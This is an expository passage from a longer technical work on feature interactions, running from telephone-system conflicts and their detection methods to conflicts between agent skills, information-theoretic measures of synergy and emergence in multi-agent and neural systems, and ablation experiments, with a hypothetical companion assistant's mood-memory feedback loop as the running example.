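Researchers needed common examples to compare their methods. In 1993 Cameron and colleagues published a benchmark of interactions between telephone features, grouped by cause. The three main causes are violated assumptions, limits on what the network can support, and problems that come with any distributed system.

Several of Zave's examples fit these groups. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, and the forwarding feature replaces the caller's number with Bob's. Carol has blocked Alice, but when Alice rings Bob, the call still reaches Carol because call blocking treats the number it receives as the caller's. The telephone keypad is an example of limited support. A traveller charges a call to a credit card, reaches a voicemail service and presses "#" to enter a command. The credit-card feature then ends the call, because it uses the same key to start a new one.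 The two copies of Call ASAP belong in the third group.

The cause of an interaction suggests how to repair it. A network with a separate signal for each command would help the traveller, but it would not prevent Carol's unwanted call. If the developers' guess about the companion assistant is right, its gloomy replies have the same kind of cause as Carol's call. The memory works correctly only if the mood score describes the user, and this stops being true once the tracker also reads the assistant's replies.

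The feature interaction workshops, held since 1992, then organised contests. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) describes the first. Six contestants entered. Contestants received ten features in February 1998 and had five months to analyse them, then received two more and had about a fortnight for those. *Second Feature Interaction Contest* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) encouraged entrants to look for interactions among three features as well as two.

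du Bousquet was on the team that won in 1998, and the account is unusually frank about what went wrong. The team translated every feature into an automaton and wrote five to ten properties for each configuration of one or two features. A program then played the part of the telephone users. It lifted receivers, dialled and hung up at random, within the limits of what is physically possible, while a second program watched for violations. Each of the 78 configurations went through about a million test cases.

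The team found 83 interactions. The organisers had drawn up a list of the interactions they considered valid, and by that standard 14 of the 83 were false and the team had missed 19. (The paper also says that three quarters of the 83 were valid, which does not quite fit. On either count, the team found a little over three quarters of the valid ones.)

Both kinds of error, missed interactions and false ones, came mainly from the properties. The team missed some interactions that arose because hanging up ends a call under most features but can be a step within the call under call waiting. The informal descriptions did not mention the end of a call, so none of the properties did either. The false interactions arose because the team read too much into the descriptions. A feature called Teen Line blocks outgoing calls during homework hours, and the team inferred that the subscriber should pay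 for no calls in those hours. The program therefore reported a violation when call forwarding added a charge, but the organisers did not regard the rule about charges as a requirement.

The interactions the team found also depended on how it combined the features. Suppose a subscriber has caller display and also forwards all calls. The forwarded call rings on another phone, but the caller's number appears on the subscriber's own phone. When the team gave forwarding priority over caller display, this interaction disappeared because the forwarding feature's output overwrote the display. It reappeared when neither feature had priority. A priority rule may therefore be a sensible fix, but engineers who build it into the model before looking for interactions will find fewer of them.

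The model checker confirmed six of the twelve interactions that random testing had found in the same pairs of features. The other six were in the four pairs the checker could not handle. Where it finished, it could prove that a property holds in every case, which testing cannot do. But the team once proved a property that was false, because their description of how telephone users behave was too restrictive.

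### The evidence from industry

Calder and colleagues found about four publications on formal methods for every two on software engineering and one on methods that work while the system is running. Most case studies were small, and researchers usually tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, although the aim was to find new ones. An exception was Holzmann and Smith's work at Lucent, where they used the SPIN model checker to verify parts of a commercial access server.

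In their review, Calder and colleagues ask whether the field had solved its problem and first answer that "we have failed thus far". They then qualify this, because the research had explained why features are so hard to combine and had produced better tools. They also point out that telephone companies were reluctant to discuss their methods, so the shortage of published successes does not prove that nobody was using them. The contest is better evidence than most of the case studies, since the organisers compiled their own list of answers. It shows that a skilled team could find most of the known interactions among a dozen features, although a real exchange had hundreds of features.

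Researchers responded to the problem of scale with filtering. Before the full analysis, engineers use a quick test to discard pairs of features that are unlikely to interact, for example because they never respond to the same event or use the same resource. Calder and colleagues see the popularity of filtering as an admission that automated methods are suitable only for directing a thorough manual analysis. Engineers don't examine the discarded pairs further, so a filter has to be good at keeping real conflicts, even if it also keeps some harmless pairs.

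### Settling conflicts while the system runs

If engineers cannot find every conflict in advance, they can have the system handle conflicts as they occur. A feature manager is a program that does this by watching the messages in the network and deciding which features may act. Some managers consult tables that engineers have prepared. A table with one entry per feature stays manageable, but a table with one entry per pair grows with the square of the number of features, because engineers must compare each new feature with all the old ones.

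Marples and Magill designed a manager that needs no tables. It treats any event that more than one feature tries to handle as an interaction. It tries each possible response, undoing it before moving to the next, and then chooses one by a simple order of precedence. It would detect call waiting and call forwarding competing for a busy line, but would probably miss A's call to C, because screening acts when A dials and forwarding acts later, when the call reaches B.

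In other designs, each feature has a software agent that negotiates with the others, exchanging proposals until they find an outcome all can accept. In one version, every agent rates the possible outcomes from 0 to 100, and in a conflict the system chooses the one with the highest rating.

Detecting a conflict at run time is easier than resolving it, because the manager has so little information about the features. Calder and colleagues say that many designs simply end the call, and they ask whether this is so bad, given that a call is cheap and a good resolution might confuse the users anyway. A companion assistant could similarly send a bland reply when its components conflict, which would be fine occasionally but tiresome if it happened often.

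Run-time methods have a clear advantage when different companies supply the features. *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2003) assumes a market in which suppliers cannot or will not share information, and combines analysis done beforehand with a manager that works during the call. Developers who rent their language model from another company are in much the same position.

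### Limiting interactions by design

A third approach is to restrict how features can affect one another. Zave recommends Distributed Feature Composition, an architecture that she and Michael Jackson developed at AT&T. Each feature is a separate box, and the system sets up a call by linking the relevant boxes in a chain between the two telephones. A box handles only the signals that pass through it and needs no information about which other boxes are present. If it has nothing to do, it passes everything on unchanged. The order of the boxes follows explicit rules, so engineers can tell which feature acts first. They still have to decide whether A should be able to reach C through B, but they now make that decision at a definite point in the design.

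Kästner and colleagues consider designing for unknown interactions probably the most powerful strategy. They divide it into isolation and resolution. Android isolates apps by preventing them from reading one another's files or internal state and making them communicate through channels that the operating system controls. Complete isolation is rarely desirable because people want components to work together, so the aim is to confine interactions to a few places where the system can check them.

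A default resolution rule then settles any conflict that arises in one of those places, whether or not anyone foresaw it. In a self-driving car, the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may give different speeds, and the car can always use the lowest. When several Android apps can play a video, the user chooses one.

The speed rule works because slower is nearly always safer, but in many conflicts neither option is reliably safer. Calder and colleagues describe a thief who hits the front of a parked car, which unlocks all the doors because the safety feature treats the impact as an accident and is designed to let passengers out. A rule that always keeps the doors locked would be worse. Engineers would need to add information to the decision, such as whether anyone is in the car. Similarly, the rule "when in doubt, leave out the sad memory" would be wrong for a companion assistant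 whose user writes on the anniversary of a death.

### When the components have learned their behaviour

The formal definition begins with F₁ ⊨ φ₁, meaning that a feature satisfies its property on its own. A learned component rarely meets this condition, because its developers have only a success rate on a sample of inputs. Kästner and colleagues write that such measurements do "not compose nicely."

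For example, suppose the companion's mood tracker gives a good score for 90% of messages, and the memory returns suitable entries for 90%. If these rates hold in the assembled assistant, both components succeed on between 80% and 90% of messages: 80% if their failures never coincide, and 90% if they always do. Adding a language model that also succeeds on 90% widens the range for all three to between 70% and 90%.

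In practice the rates may not carry over at all, because combining the components changes what each one receives. The reviewers who approved the language model's replies may have seen replies based on a mix of happy and sad entries, but by the ninth day the memory is sending mostly sad ones. The 90% figure is then a poor guide to the model's replies to this user. Developers also cannot assume that improving one component will improve the whole, as experiments on the image-captioning system showed.

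One could object that ordinary software seldom has proper specifications either. Kästner and colleagues agree that most are informal, incomplete or missing. But programmers can usually produce one when they need it, by asking what a function is supposed to return and agreeing on an answer. For "write a kind reply", the discussion would end with a few examples and some disagreement. The gap is one of degree, and they suggest several partial substitutes for a full specification:

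- a statement of each component's goal, which may reveal that two goals overlap or conflict
- a list of the resources that each component uses or controls
- a record of the assumptions behind the training data, in the style of the model cards and datasheets that some developers already publish
- invariants, meaning things that should hold whatever the other components do, such as a self-driving car's ability to recognise an obvious traffic light.

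For the companion, the list of resources is probably the most useful. The tracker reads the conversation and writes the mood score. The memory reads the score and writes part of the language model's input. The model reads that input and adds a reply to the conversation. A developer who puts these facts in a table can see the loop in a few minutes, without defining a correct reply. The table will not show whether the loop makes the gloom worse or lets it fade, but developers can use it to identify which connection to test.

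Kästner and colleagues are not very optimistic about finding interactions this way, because even weak specifications are hard to write, and they put more hope in system design. They observe that learned components are already fairly well isolated, since they exchange only limited messages. That was a reasonable description in 2021, but it fits a language model less well, because much of what the model receives is free text, and a paragraph from the memory can change the tone, subject and purpose of a reply all at once.

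### Hazard analysis without a formal model

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the harm that people want to avoid. It treats a system as a set of controllers that act on other parts and receive feedback from them. It needs a diagram and a group of people who know the system. Applied to the companion, its four steps might go like this:

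1. **Name the losses and hazards.** The loss is that the assistant distresses a user. One hazard is that it brings up a bereavement that the user has not mentioned.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The memory controls which past events the language model receives, and the mood score is its feedback about the user.
3. **Look for unsafe actions.** For each action, the analysts ask whether harm could follow if a component fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Supplying a sad entry after a neutral message is unsafe, and so is doing it day after day.
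4. **Ask how each could happen.** The memory supplies sad entries because the score is low. The score may be low because the tracker has been reading the assistant's own replies.

None of these steps requires a specification of a good reply, and the fourth leads to the suspected cause even though every component may be working as intended. The method also covers loops that run through the user, provided the analysts include the user in the diagram. But no program checks that they have thought of everything, and the analysis does not show how likely a scenario is. It also depends heavily on the first step. Analysts who listed only false statements and leaks of private information as losses might never ask about the dog, and the requirement they missed would be one of Rushby's unanticipated requirements.

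### Conflicts between written instructions

Developers now specify much of a language model's behaviour through written instructions. An AI agent may load several "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that different people have written for tasks such as editing spreadsheets. The old problem of feature interaction can occur between these skills, and language models can look for it by comparing the instructions.

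*SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that finds and resolves such conflicts before the agent starts work. It first splits every skill into single constraints and gives each one a type (format, behaviour, tool, priority or style) and a scope, meaning the situations in which it applies. The scope prevents some false alarms. For example, one spreadsheet skill may recommend an outside software library for editing, while another permits only standard libraries for auditing. These constraints don't conflict, because editing and auditing are different stages of the work.

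The system then filters the pairs, much as the telephone engineers did. A strict rule keeps a pair only if both constraints have the same type and their scopes overlap. A fallback rule restores some of the discarded pairs, such as those with an uncertain type, a constraint that applies everywhere, or very similar wording. Together the two rules kept 7.8% to 19.0% of the possible pairs in three collections of skills. A language model then classifies each remaining pair as a hard conflict, a competing preference, a repetition or compatible, and a second model re-examines the low-confidence verdicts.

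The researchers measured accuracy on 300 human-labelled pairs, 60 of them incompatible and 240 compatible. Precision is the share of reported conflicts that are real, recall is the share of real conflicts that the system reports, and F1 is an average of the two that is high only when both are high.

| Filter | Conflicts found (of 60) | False alarms (of 240) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
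| Strict rule only | 36 | 5 | 0.878 | 0.600 | 0.713 |
| Strict rule and fallback | 50 | 9 | 0.847 | 0.833 | 0.840 |
| No filter | 55 | 24 | 0.696 | 0.917 | 0.791 |

The strict rule missed 24 real conflicts, mostly because the system had misjudged a constraint's type or scope, or because the two constraints were of different types. Dropping the filter found the most conflicts, but on a separate set of pairs it cost more than four times as much as the fallback. It also led to worse results on spreadsheet tasks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the system damaged good instructions by trying to resolve conflicts that did not exist.

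Precision would probably be lower than 0.847 in ordinary use, where real conflicts are likely to be rarer than in this test, in which they made up a fifth of the pairs. If only one pair in a hundred were a real conflict and the system made errors at the same rates, then among 10,000 pairs it would find 83 of the 100 real conflicts and raise about 370 false alarms. Fewer than one report in five would be right. That may be acceptable if a person reads the reports, but it is riskier if the system rewrites the instructions by itself.

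Resolving the conflicts by merging the skills raised the success rate on three sets of agent tasks by 3.8 to 4.8 percentage points over a simpler method, in which a language model rewrites the combined instructions, criticises the result and revises it. The benefit was much larger when there were many instructions. On programming problems with four skills loaded, success fell from 71% to 28% as the number of unresolved constraints rose from 20 to 140, but only from 83% to 71% with the merged version.

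Another of the researchers' results fits the formal definition poorly. The success rate on the programming problems was 82% with a single skill, 72% with an added hard conflict, and 76% with added instructions that only repeated existing ones. Repeated instructions cannot contradict each other, so a check for inconsistent properties would not flag them, even though they lowered the success rate.

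*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice conflicting instructions by themselves and ask about them, using requests such as one for an email of exactly five sentences that must also contain at least ten. When asked directly whether a request contained a conflict, the best two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached average F1 scores of 91.5% and 87.3%. Most of the models had more trouble detecting conflicts between constraints of different types, which SkillFusion's strict rule also misses.

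When the researchers gave the models the requests without telling them to check for conflicts, most went ahead without comment. GPT-4o did so for 97.5% of the requests with one or two conflicts, and even Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict in only 45%. When told to check first, the models mentioned conflicts far more often, but GPT-4o then asked for clarification on 40% of the requests that had no conflict. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a developer should not take the lack of a warning as evidence that a model's instructions agree.

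### Properties that nobody wrote down

In each of these methods, somebody has to define what counts as a fault. Engineers can run the behaviour-only methods without writing properties for their own features because the program's designers have already written some, such as "the system never deadlocks". The program can report only violations of those properties. The winning team in the contest missed 19 interactions, which gives some idea of how much this limitation matters.

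The properties that the companion's component tests check are consistent with one another, and the assistant may satisfy all of them each time it mentions the dog. Even a model checker with unlimited memory would find no conflict or violation.

If the developers had also written the missing rule against raising a bereavement, they could have compared the written instructions and found that this rule conflicts with the language model's instruction to use whatever the memory returns. They could also have had the system remove entries about a bereavement before the model receives them. This is fairly routine engineering once the rule exists, but none of these methods would have shown the developers that they needed the rule.

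## Measuring synergy between parts

Even when developers cannot specify what a good reply is, they can log what each component produced and how the whole system behaved. They can then use information theory to measure how much the components' outputs reveal about an outcome, separately and together. Synergy is the information that two components provide together but neither provides alone. Some researchers want to make synergy the test of whether a behaviour is emergent.

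### Information in bits

Suppose that half of the companion's replies are gloomy. Anyone guessing the tone of the next reply faces one bit of uncertainty, the same as for the toss of a fair coin. If only a quarter were gloomy, the uncertainty would be 0.811 bits, because the guess "not gloomy" would usually be right. In general, the uncertainty, or entropy, of an outcome Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

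where p(y) is the probability of each possible value y.

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. If gloomy and cheerful replies were equally common and the mood score always matched the tone, the score would give one bit of information about the reply. If it matched nine times out of ten, it would give 0.531 bits, and if it matched half the time, it would give none. Mutual information detects any kind of dependence, including kinds that ordinary correlation misses. But it is symmetrical, meaning the score gives as much information about the reply as the reply gives about the score, so it cannot show which influenced the other.

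### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains synergy using the example of two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other containing the key. Neither letter alone reveals anything about the message, but together they reveal all of it, so the information is synergistic. If both letters contained the plain message, the information would be redundant.

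Mutual information alone does not separate these cases. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a method that does, partial information decomposition. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and an outcome Y, it divides the total into redundant information (Red), information unique to each source (Un₁ and Un₂) and synergistic information (Syn):

I(X₁;Y) = Red + Un₁

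I(X₂;Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁,X₂;Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The data supply the three quantities on the left, which leaves three equations with four unknowns. Somebody has to add a rule for one of the unknowns, usually redundancy. A popular choice is the minimum rule:

Red = min{I(X₁;Y), I(X₂;Y)}

This assumes that the other source provides all the information that the less informative one does. Williams and Beer's own measure is similar, but it takes the minimum separately for each possible outcome and then averages. The two measures agree in all the examples below.

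Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits, like two coin tosses recorded as 0 or 1. Let Y be their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Knowing only X₁ doesn't help predict Y, because Y still depends on the other toss, and the same is true of X₂. Together they determine Y completely. Redundancy and unique information are therefore zero, and the one bit of information they provide about Y is all synergy.

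Under the rule AND, Y is 1 only when both inputs are 1. The calculation takes a few more steps:

1. Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The two inputs together determine it, so I(X₁,X₂;Y) is also 0.811.
2. If X₁ is 0, Y is certainly 0. If X₁ is 1, Y depends on X₂, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. The average is 0.5 bits.
3. X₁ alone therefore provides 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits, and so does X₂.
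4. By the minimum rule, redundancy is 0.311 bits, which leaves no unique information.
5. Synergy is the remainder, 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits.

The table adds two simpler rules, in which Y is the sum of the inputs or just a record of both.

| Outcome Y | Bits from both inputs | Bits from each alone | Synergy by the minimum rule | Smallest possible synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
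| AND | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.189 |
| Sum of the inputs (0, 1 or 2) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Record of both inputs | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

### The choice of redundancy measure

The last row looks wrong. A file that stores two unrelated facts side by side has not combined them, yet the minimum rule gives it a full bit of synergy, twice as much as AND. Each input provides one bit, and because the rule compares only amounts, it counts them as the same bit even though they concern different facts. Liardi and colleagues report that critics raised this objection to Williams and Beer's measure almost immediately.

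Researchers also disagree about AND. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that two independent inputs have no information about each other and so cannot provide the same information about anything else. On this view, redundancy is zero and synergy is only 0.189 bits. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (Harder, Salge and Polani, 2012) allows for redundancy that comes from the rule connecting inputs to outcome, even when the inputs are independent. This view has some merit, because a 0 on either input is enough to show that Y is 0.

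Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. Better mathematics alone will not settle the matter, because some of the properties people want in a measure are incompatible. One of these, the identity property, requires redundancy to equal the information the inputs have about each other when the outcome is just a record of the inputs. A measure with this property would correct the last row of the table. But *Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) proves that with three or more inputs, no measure can have this property while also satisfying Williams and Beer's basic axioms and avoiding negative amounts of information.

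For two sources, the disagreement at least has limits. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, show that every decomposition without negative terms falls between two extremes. The minimum rule gives the most synergy. The least is

max{0, I(X₁,X₂;Y) − I(X₁;Y) − I(X₂;Y)}

which is the last column of the table. For XOR the extremes coincide, so the choice of measure makes no difference. For AND they are 0.189 and 0.5 bits. A developer who reports both numbers does not have to take sides, and if the smaller one is above zero, all these measures agree that there is some synergy.

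### Synergy as a criterion for emergence

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) complain that AI researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for anyone to compare or dispute their claims. They propose that a system's behaviour is emergent "only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes". The same criterion applies to parts of a neural network, groups of AI agents, and teams of people and AI.

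They describe three tests that all measure how well the present state of a system predicts a later one. In the formulas below, X₁ to Xₙ are the present states of the parts, V is some feature of the whole, and a prime (′) marks the value a fixed number of steps later.

The *emergence capacity* test takes two parts at a time and asks whether together they provide synergistic information about their joint future:

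Syn(Xᵢ, Xⱼ; Xᵢ′Xⱼ′) > 0

Nobody has to choose a feature of the whole to run it, but it can miss synergy that needs three or more parts.

The *unique information* test asks whether V reveals something about the system's future that the individual parts do not:

Un(V; X′ | X) > 0

Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires detailed statistics on all the parts at once, which are rarely available.

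The *practical criterion* is easier to calculate. It compares how well V predicts its own future with the sum of what the parts predict about it separately:

Ψ = I(V; V′) − Σₖ I(Xₖ; V′) > 0

Suppose two components switch between 0 and 1 at random but always together, so whether they match never changes. Let V record whether they match. If they are equally likely to start out matching or differing, V gives one bit of information about its own future and neither component alone gives any, so Ψ is 1.

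### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied two of these tests to groups of ten AI agents, all running on GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten proposals must add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate or see one another's guesses, and they do not know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

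The obvious strategy, halving the remaining range each time, fails if every agent follows it. If the target is 137 and ten agents all guess 13, their guesses add up to 130, which is too low. If they all guess 14, the total is 140, which is too high. They can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, some agents have to guess differently from the others. For example, seven could guess 14 and three could guess 13.

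Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving. In the persona condition, each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, the agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

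Groups can show patterns over time without coordinating, so Riedl compared the measurements with those from scrambled records. One scramble swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which preserved the group's total but erased any agent's stable role. Another cut the record into short blocks of rounds and shuffled them. In most analyses, Riedl also removed steady trends from the data, and in one stricter version subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that all use binary search and never coordinate.

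The p-values in this table are the probabilities of seeing scores this high if there were no real effect.

| Measurement | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that individually pass the emergence capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| Sets of three agents predict the group's next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
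| Emergence capacity, finer data, trends removed | p = 0.0004 | p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | p = 0.99 |
| Emergence capacity, finer data, halving strategy removed | p = 0.999 | p = 0.90 | p = 0.025 |

Riedl concludes that the instruction to think about others turns a collection of agents into a coordinated group. The third row supports this fairly well, since only groups given that instruction had a predictable collective state. But that row measures total information, and a follow-up analysis found that sets of three agents predicted little more than their best pair. Riedl describes this as robust but redundant alignment, so the result is not good evidence of synergy.

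The evidence for synergy depends on the baseline. With trends removed, the plain and persona groups pass and the groups told to think about others fail. With the halving strategy removed, only the groups told to think about others pass. Riedl prefers the second baseline because it is stricter, which is reasonable, but a p-value of 0.025 in one condition out of three is modest support, since at least one of three independent tests would reach that value by chance about 7% of the time. The same condition was also the only one to pass in an analysis of the first ten rounds, which gives some further support.

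The raw emergence capacity score can be positive even when the agents do not affect each other. Suppose two unconnected agents each guess either high or low, and each repeats its last choice nine times out of ten. Each agent's present choice provides 0.531 bits of information about the pair's future, and the two together provide 1.062 bits. Under the minimum rule, half of that total counts as synergy. This is a noisy version of the earlier example, the record of two unrelated facts. A scramble corrects for this false synergy only if it preserves each agent's habits while breaking the links between agents. Shuffling short blocks also breaks up the habits, so it may leave some false synergy in the result.

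A developer also could not use the practical criterion to diagnose a single group. Only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The result is highly significant only when Riedl combines hundreds of groups.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that a group needs shared direction as well as different roles, as human teams do. Three of the four other language models tested gave broadly similar results, but most groups running the small Llama 3.1 8B failed to solve the task. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others were doing, until Riedl added an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

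The coordination was unsurprising, regardless of the measurement results, because the prompt in the third condition included an instruction for each agent to adapt its guess "to complement the group".

### Synergy inside a language model

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy within single language models. The parts they studied were mostly attention heads, small units that combine information from different positions in a text. They recorded the strength of each head's output while the model answered a range of prompts in 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. They then calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads over time and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

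In several families of models, heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In saved copies of Pythia-1B from different stages of training, this pattern was absent at the start and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

These are correlations, so the researchers also ran ablations, disabling heads to see what changed. Disabling heads in order from most to least synergistic altered the models' predictions more than disabling them in random order. They also added noise to a quarter of the heads and tested the models on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell most when the noise affected the most synergistic heads and least when it affected the most redundant ones.

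This is better evidence than the rankings alone, but the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, where damage might do more harm for reasons unrelated to synergy. The comparison with random heads from the whole model does not rule this out. A fairer test would compare more and less synergistic heads within the same layer. The researchers acknowledge that they reduced each head's output to a single number and left out the multilayer perceptrons, another large part of the network.

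Riedl and Rosas describe this study and the guessing experiment as using the minimum rule. In both original papers, the main measure is Williams and Beer's, although Riedl repeated some analyses with the minimum rule. Under either measure, the record of two unrelated facts would score a full bit of synergy.

The companion's language model probably contains a good deal of synergy of this kind, but all of it lies within one component.

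### Designed rules that pass the test

Suppose the companion's developers add a rule that the assistant may bring up a past event only if the memory finds a relevant entry and the tracker scores the user as cheerful. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, this is the AND case, with 0.5 bits of synergy by the minimum rule. The developers planned this behaviour and can explain it completely. Synergy means that the outcome depends jointly on the two components, which can be true even of fully planned behaviour.

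The conflict between call waiting and call forwarding has the same form, because it occurs only if a subscriber has both features. If half of all subscribers had each feature, independently, the two features would provide 0.5 bits of synergy about whether a conflict is possible. Because this ordinary feature interaction has synergy, synergy cannot distinguish feature interaction from emergence. It also does not correspond to weak emergence, because anyone can work out the result of an AND rule without a simulation.

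In the table, even the simple sum of two inputs has at least 0.5 bits of synergy by every measure without negative terms, although each input adds the same amount whatever the other's value. Lewes would have called this effect resultant rather than emergent.

The number of bits is also a poor guide to how much a fault matters. If only one subscriber in a hundred had each feature, the same conflict would produce about 0.0008 bits of synergy, but the fault would be just as bad for anyone who had both.

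Riedl and Rosas are inconsistent about whether synergy is enough to make a rule emergent. They could fairly reply that "only if" in their definition makes synergy necessary, not sufficient. But when they discuss teams of people and AI, they write that the criterion "requires only Syn > 0" and treat positive synergy as sufficient.

They could also exclude the AND rule because it acts in a single step, whereas they describe emergent properties as arising over time. This would not exclude much, because the two components that always switch together pass the practical criterion with a full bit, and a programmer could easily write them.

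Their best reply is probably to accept these results and treat emergence as a relation between parts and whole, whether or not anyone designed or understands it. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated thought into synergy, which occurs in very simple systems. This position is consistent and would make claims of emergence easier to check. But it would also make emergence so common that the companion's developers would learn little about the fault from calling it emergent.

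### Cases the measures can miss

The companion's gloom may involve no synergy. Suppose the mood score determines which entries the memory returns, and those entries alone determine the tone of the reply. Once the developers know what the memory returned, knowing the mood score gives them no further information about the reply. Van Santen and colleagues show that in this case all decompositions without negative terms agree, and synergy is zero. By Riedl and Rosas's criterion, the gloom would not be emergent, even though one component would clearly be affecting another.

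The answer changes if the developers treat switches, rather than the components' outputs, as the sources. One switch could let the tracker read the assistant's replies, and the other could make the memory match entries to the mood. If the gloom appears only when both are on, the same fault has 0.5 bits of synergy. Both switches are always on in the released product, so a normal log would not contain these data. The developers would have to run all four combinations, as in a factorial experiment. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part or an outcome, and ask researchers to justify their choices and try alternatives.

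Redundancy can also hide synergy, because the practical criterion subtracts shared information once for every part that has it. For example, three components might all register the user's mood, which is one bit. Each also has its own random bit. Together, the three random bits determine another bit, but any one or two of them give no information about it. If V consists of the mood and this jointly determined bit, and neither changes, V gives two bits of information about its own future. Each component gives one bit, the mood, so Ψ is 2 − 3 = −1 even though there is one bit of synergy. For this reason, Riedl and Rosas treat a negative score as inconclusive. A feedback loop that made the tracker, the memory and the replies all gloomy would lower the score in the same way.

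Larger systems are harder still to measure, because information can be redundant or synergistic among any combination of the parts. Two sources give four terms, three give 18, four give 166, five give 7,579 and six give more than 7.8 million. Researchers therefore calculate only a few terms, examine pairs or triplets, or use a summary such as O-information, which measures the balance between redundancy and synergy. Ten agents form a manageable 45 pairs, but a summary of pairs can miss synergy that requires four agents at once.

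Small samples tend to inflate estimates of information. With 20 observations of two unrelated quantities that each have four possible values, the error is about 0.3 bits by a standard approximation. Riedl reduced this problem by recording each guess only as high or low, and the "finer data" in the table used three levels. A companion's logs would contain more observations, but a paragraph of text has far more than three possible values. Before measuring anything, the developers would have to reduce each paragraph to something like "mentions a loss", an outcome they would have chosen because they already suspected it.

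### Emergent abilities and scale

Most of the earlier debate about emergence in language models concerned the "emergent abilities" of larger models, an idea Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored 1% on three-digit addition, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

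Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that such jumps can come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has four digits and counts as correct only if all four are right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, and errors are independent, its score rises from 6% to 41% and then to 81%. The score seems to jump even though the model has improved steadily. Krakauer and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned how many of the reported jumps this explains.

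Krakauer and colleagues say that emergence requires a new, shorter description of a system that still predicts what it will do, and that suddenness matters little. For example, engineers can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without following each molecule. They list five possible signs of emergence, including an abrupt reorganisation as a system grows and compressed internal representations that it uses to solve problems. High test scores are not enough, because a calculator gets those too. They add that people rarely call engineered behaviour emergent, since someone designed or trained the system to produce it.

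This approach treats the companion differently than the synergy criterion does. If the developers could predict the tone of next week's conversations from today's average mood score, without knowing which entries the memory would return, they would have the kind of short description that Krakauer and colleagues want. A loop that drives every component in the same direction makes such a description more likely and also makes the components' information more redundant.

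Riedl and Rosas's criterion can depend on how performance is scored, although they present it as an improvement on the debate about scale because it does not. By the minimum rule, the sum of two inputs has one bit of synergy. If an examiner awards a pass only when the sum is 2, the outcome becomes the AND of the inputs and the synergy falls to 0.5 bits.

They do make a prediction about grokking, a sudden improvement in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. They expect the network's internal information to shift abruptly from mostly redundant to mostly synergistic when it learns to handle new examples. They will count the prediction as false if the balance instead drifts smoothly as the network memorises.

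## Controlled experiments: removing, replacing and combining components

The companion assistant's logs cover only sessions with every component switched on, so analysing them cannot show what the assistant would have done without its memory. To find out, the developers have to build and run a version without it.

### Switching off one component

An ablation removes or disables one component so that developers can compare the system with and without it. They need to choose carefully how to disable it. The companion's memory looks for entries that match the mood score, so deleting the mood tracker may also stop the memory working. The developers would then have removed two components while believing they had removed one. It is safer to keep the connection and send a constant neutral score through it.

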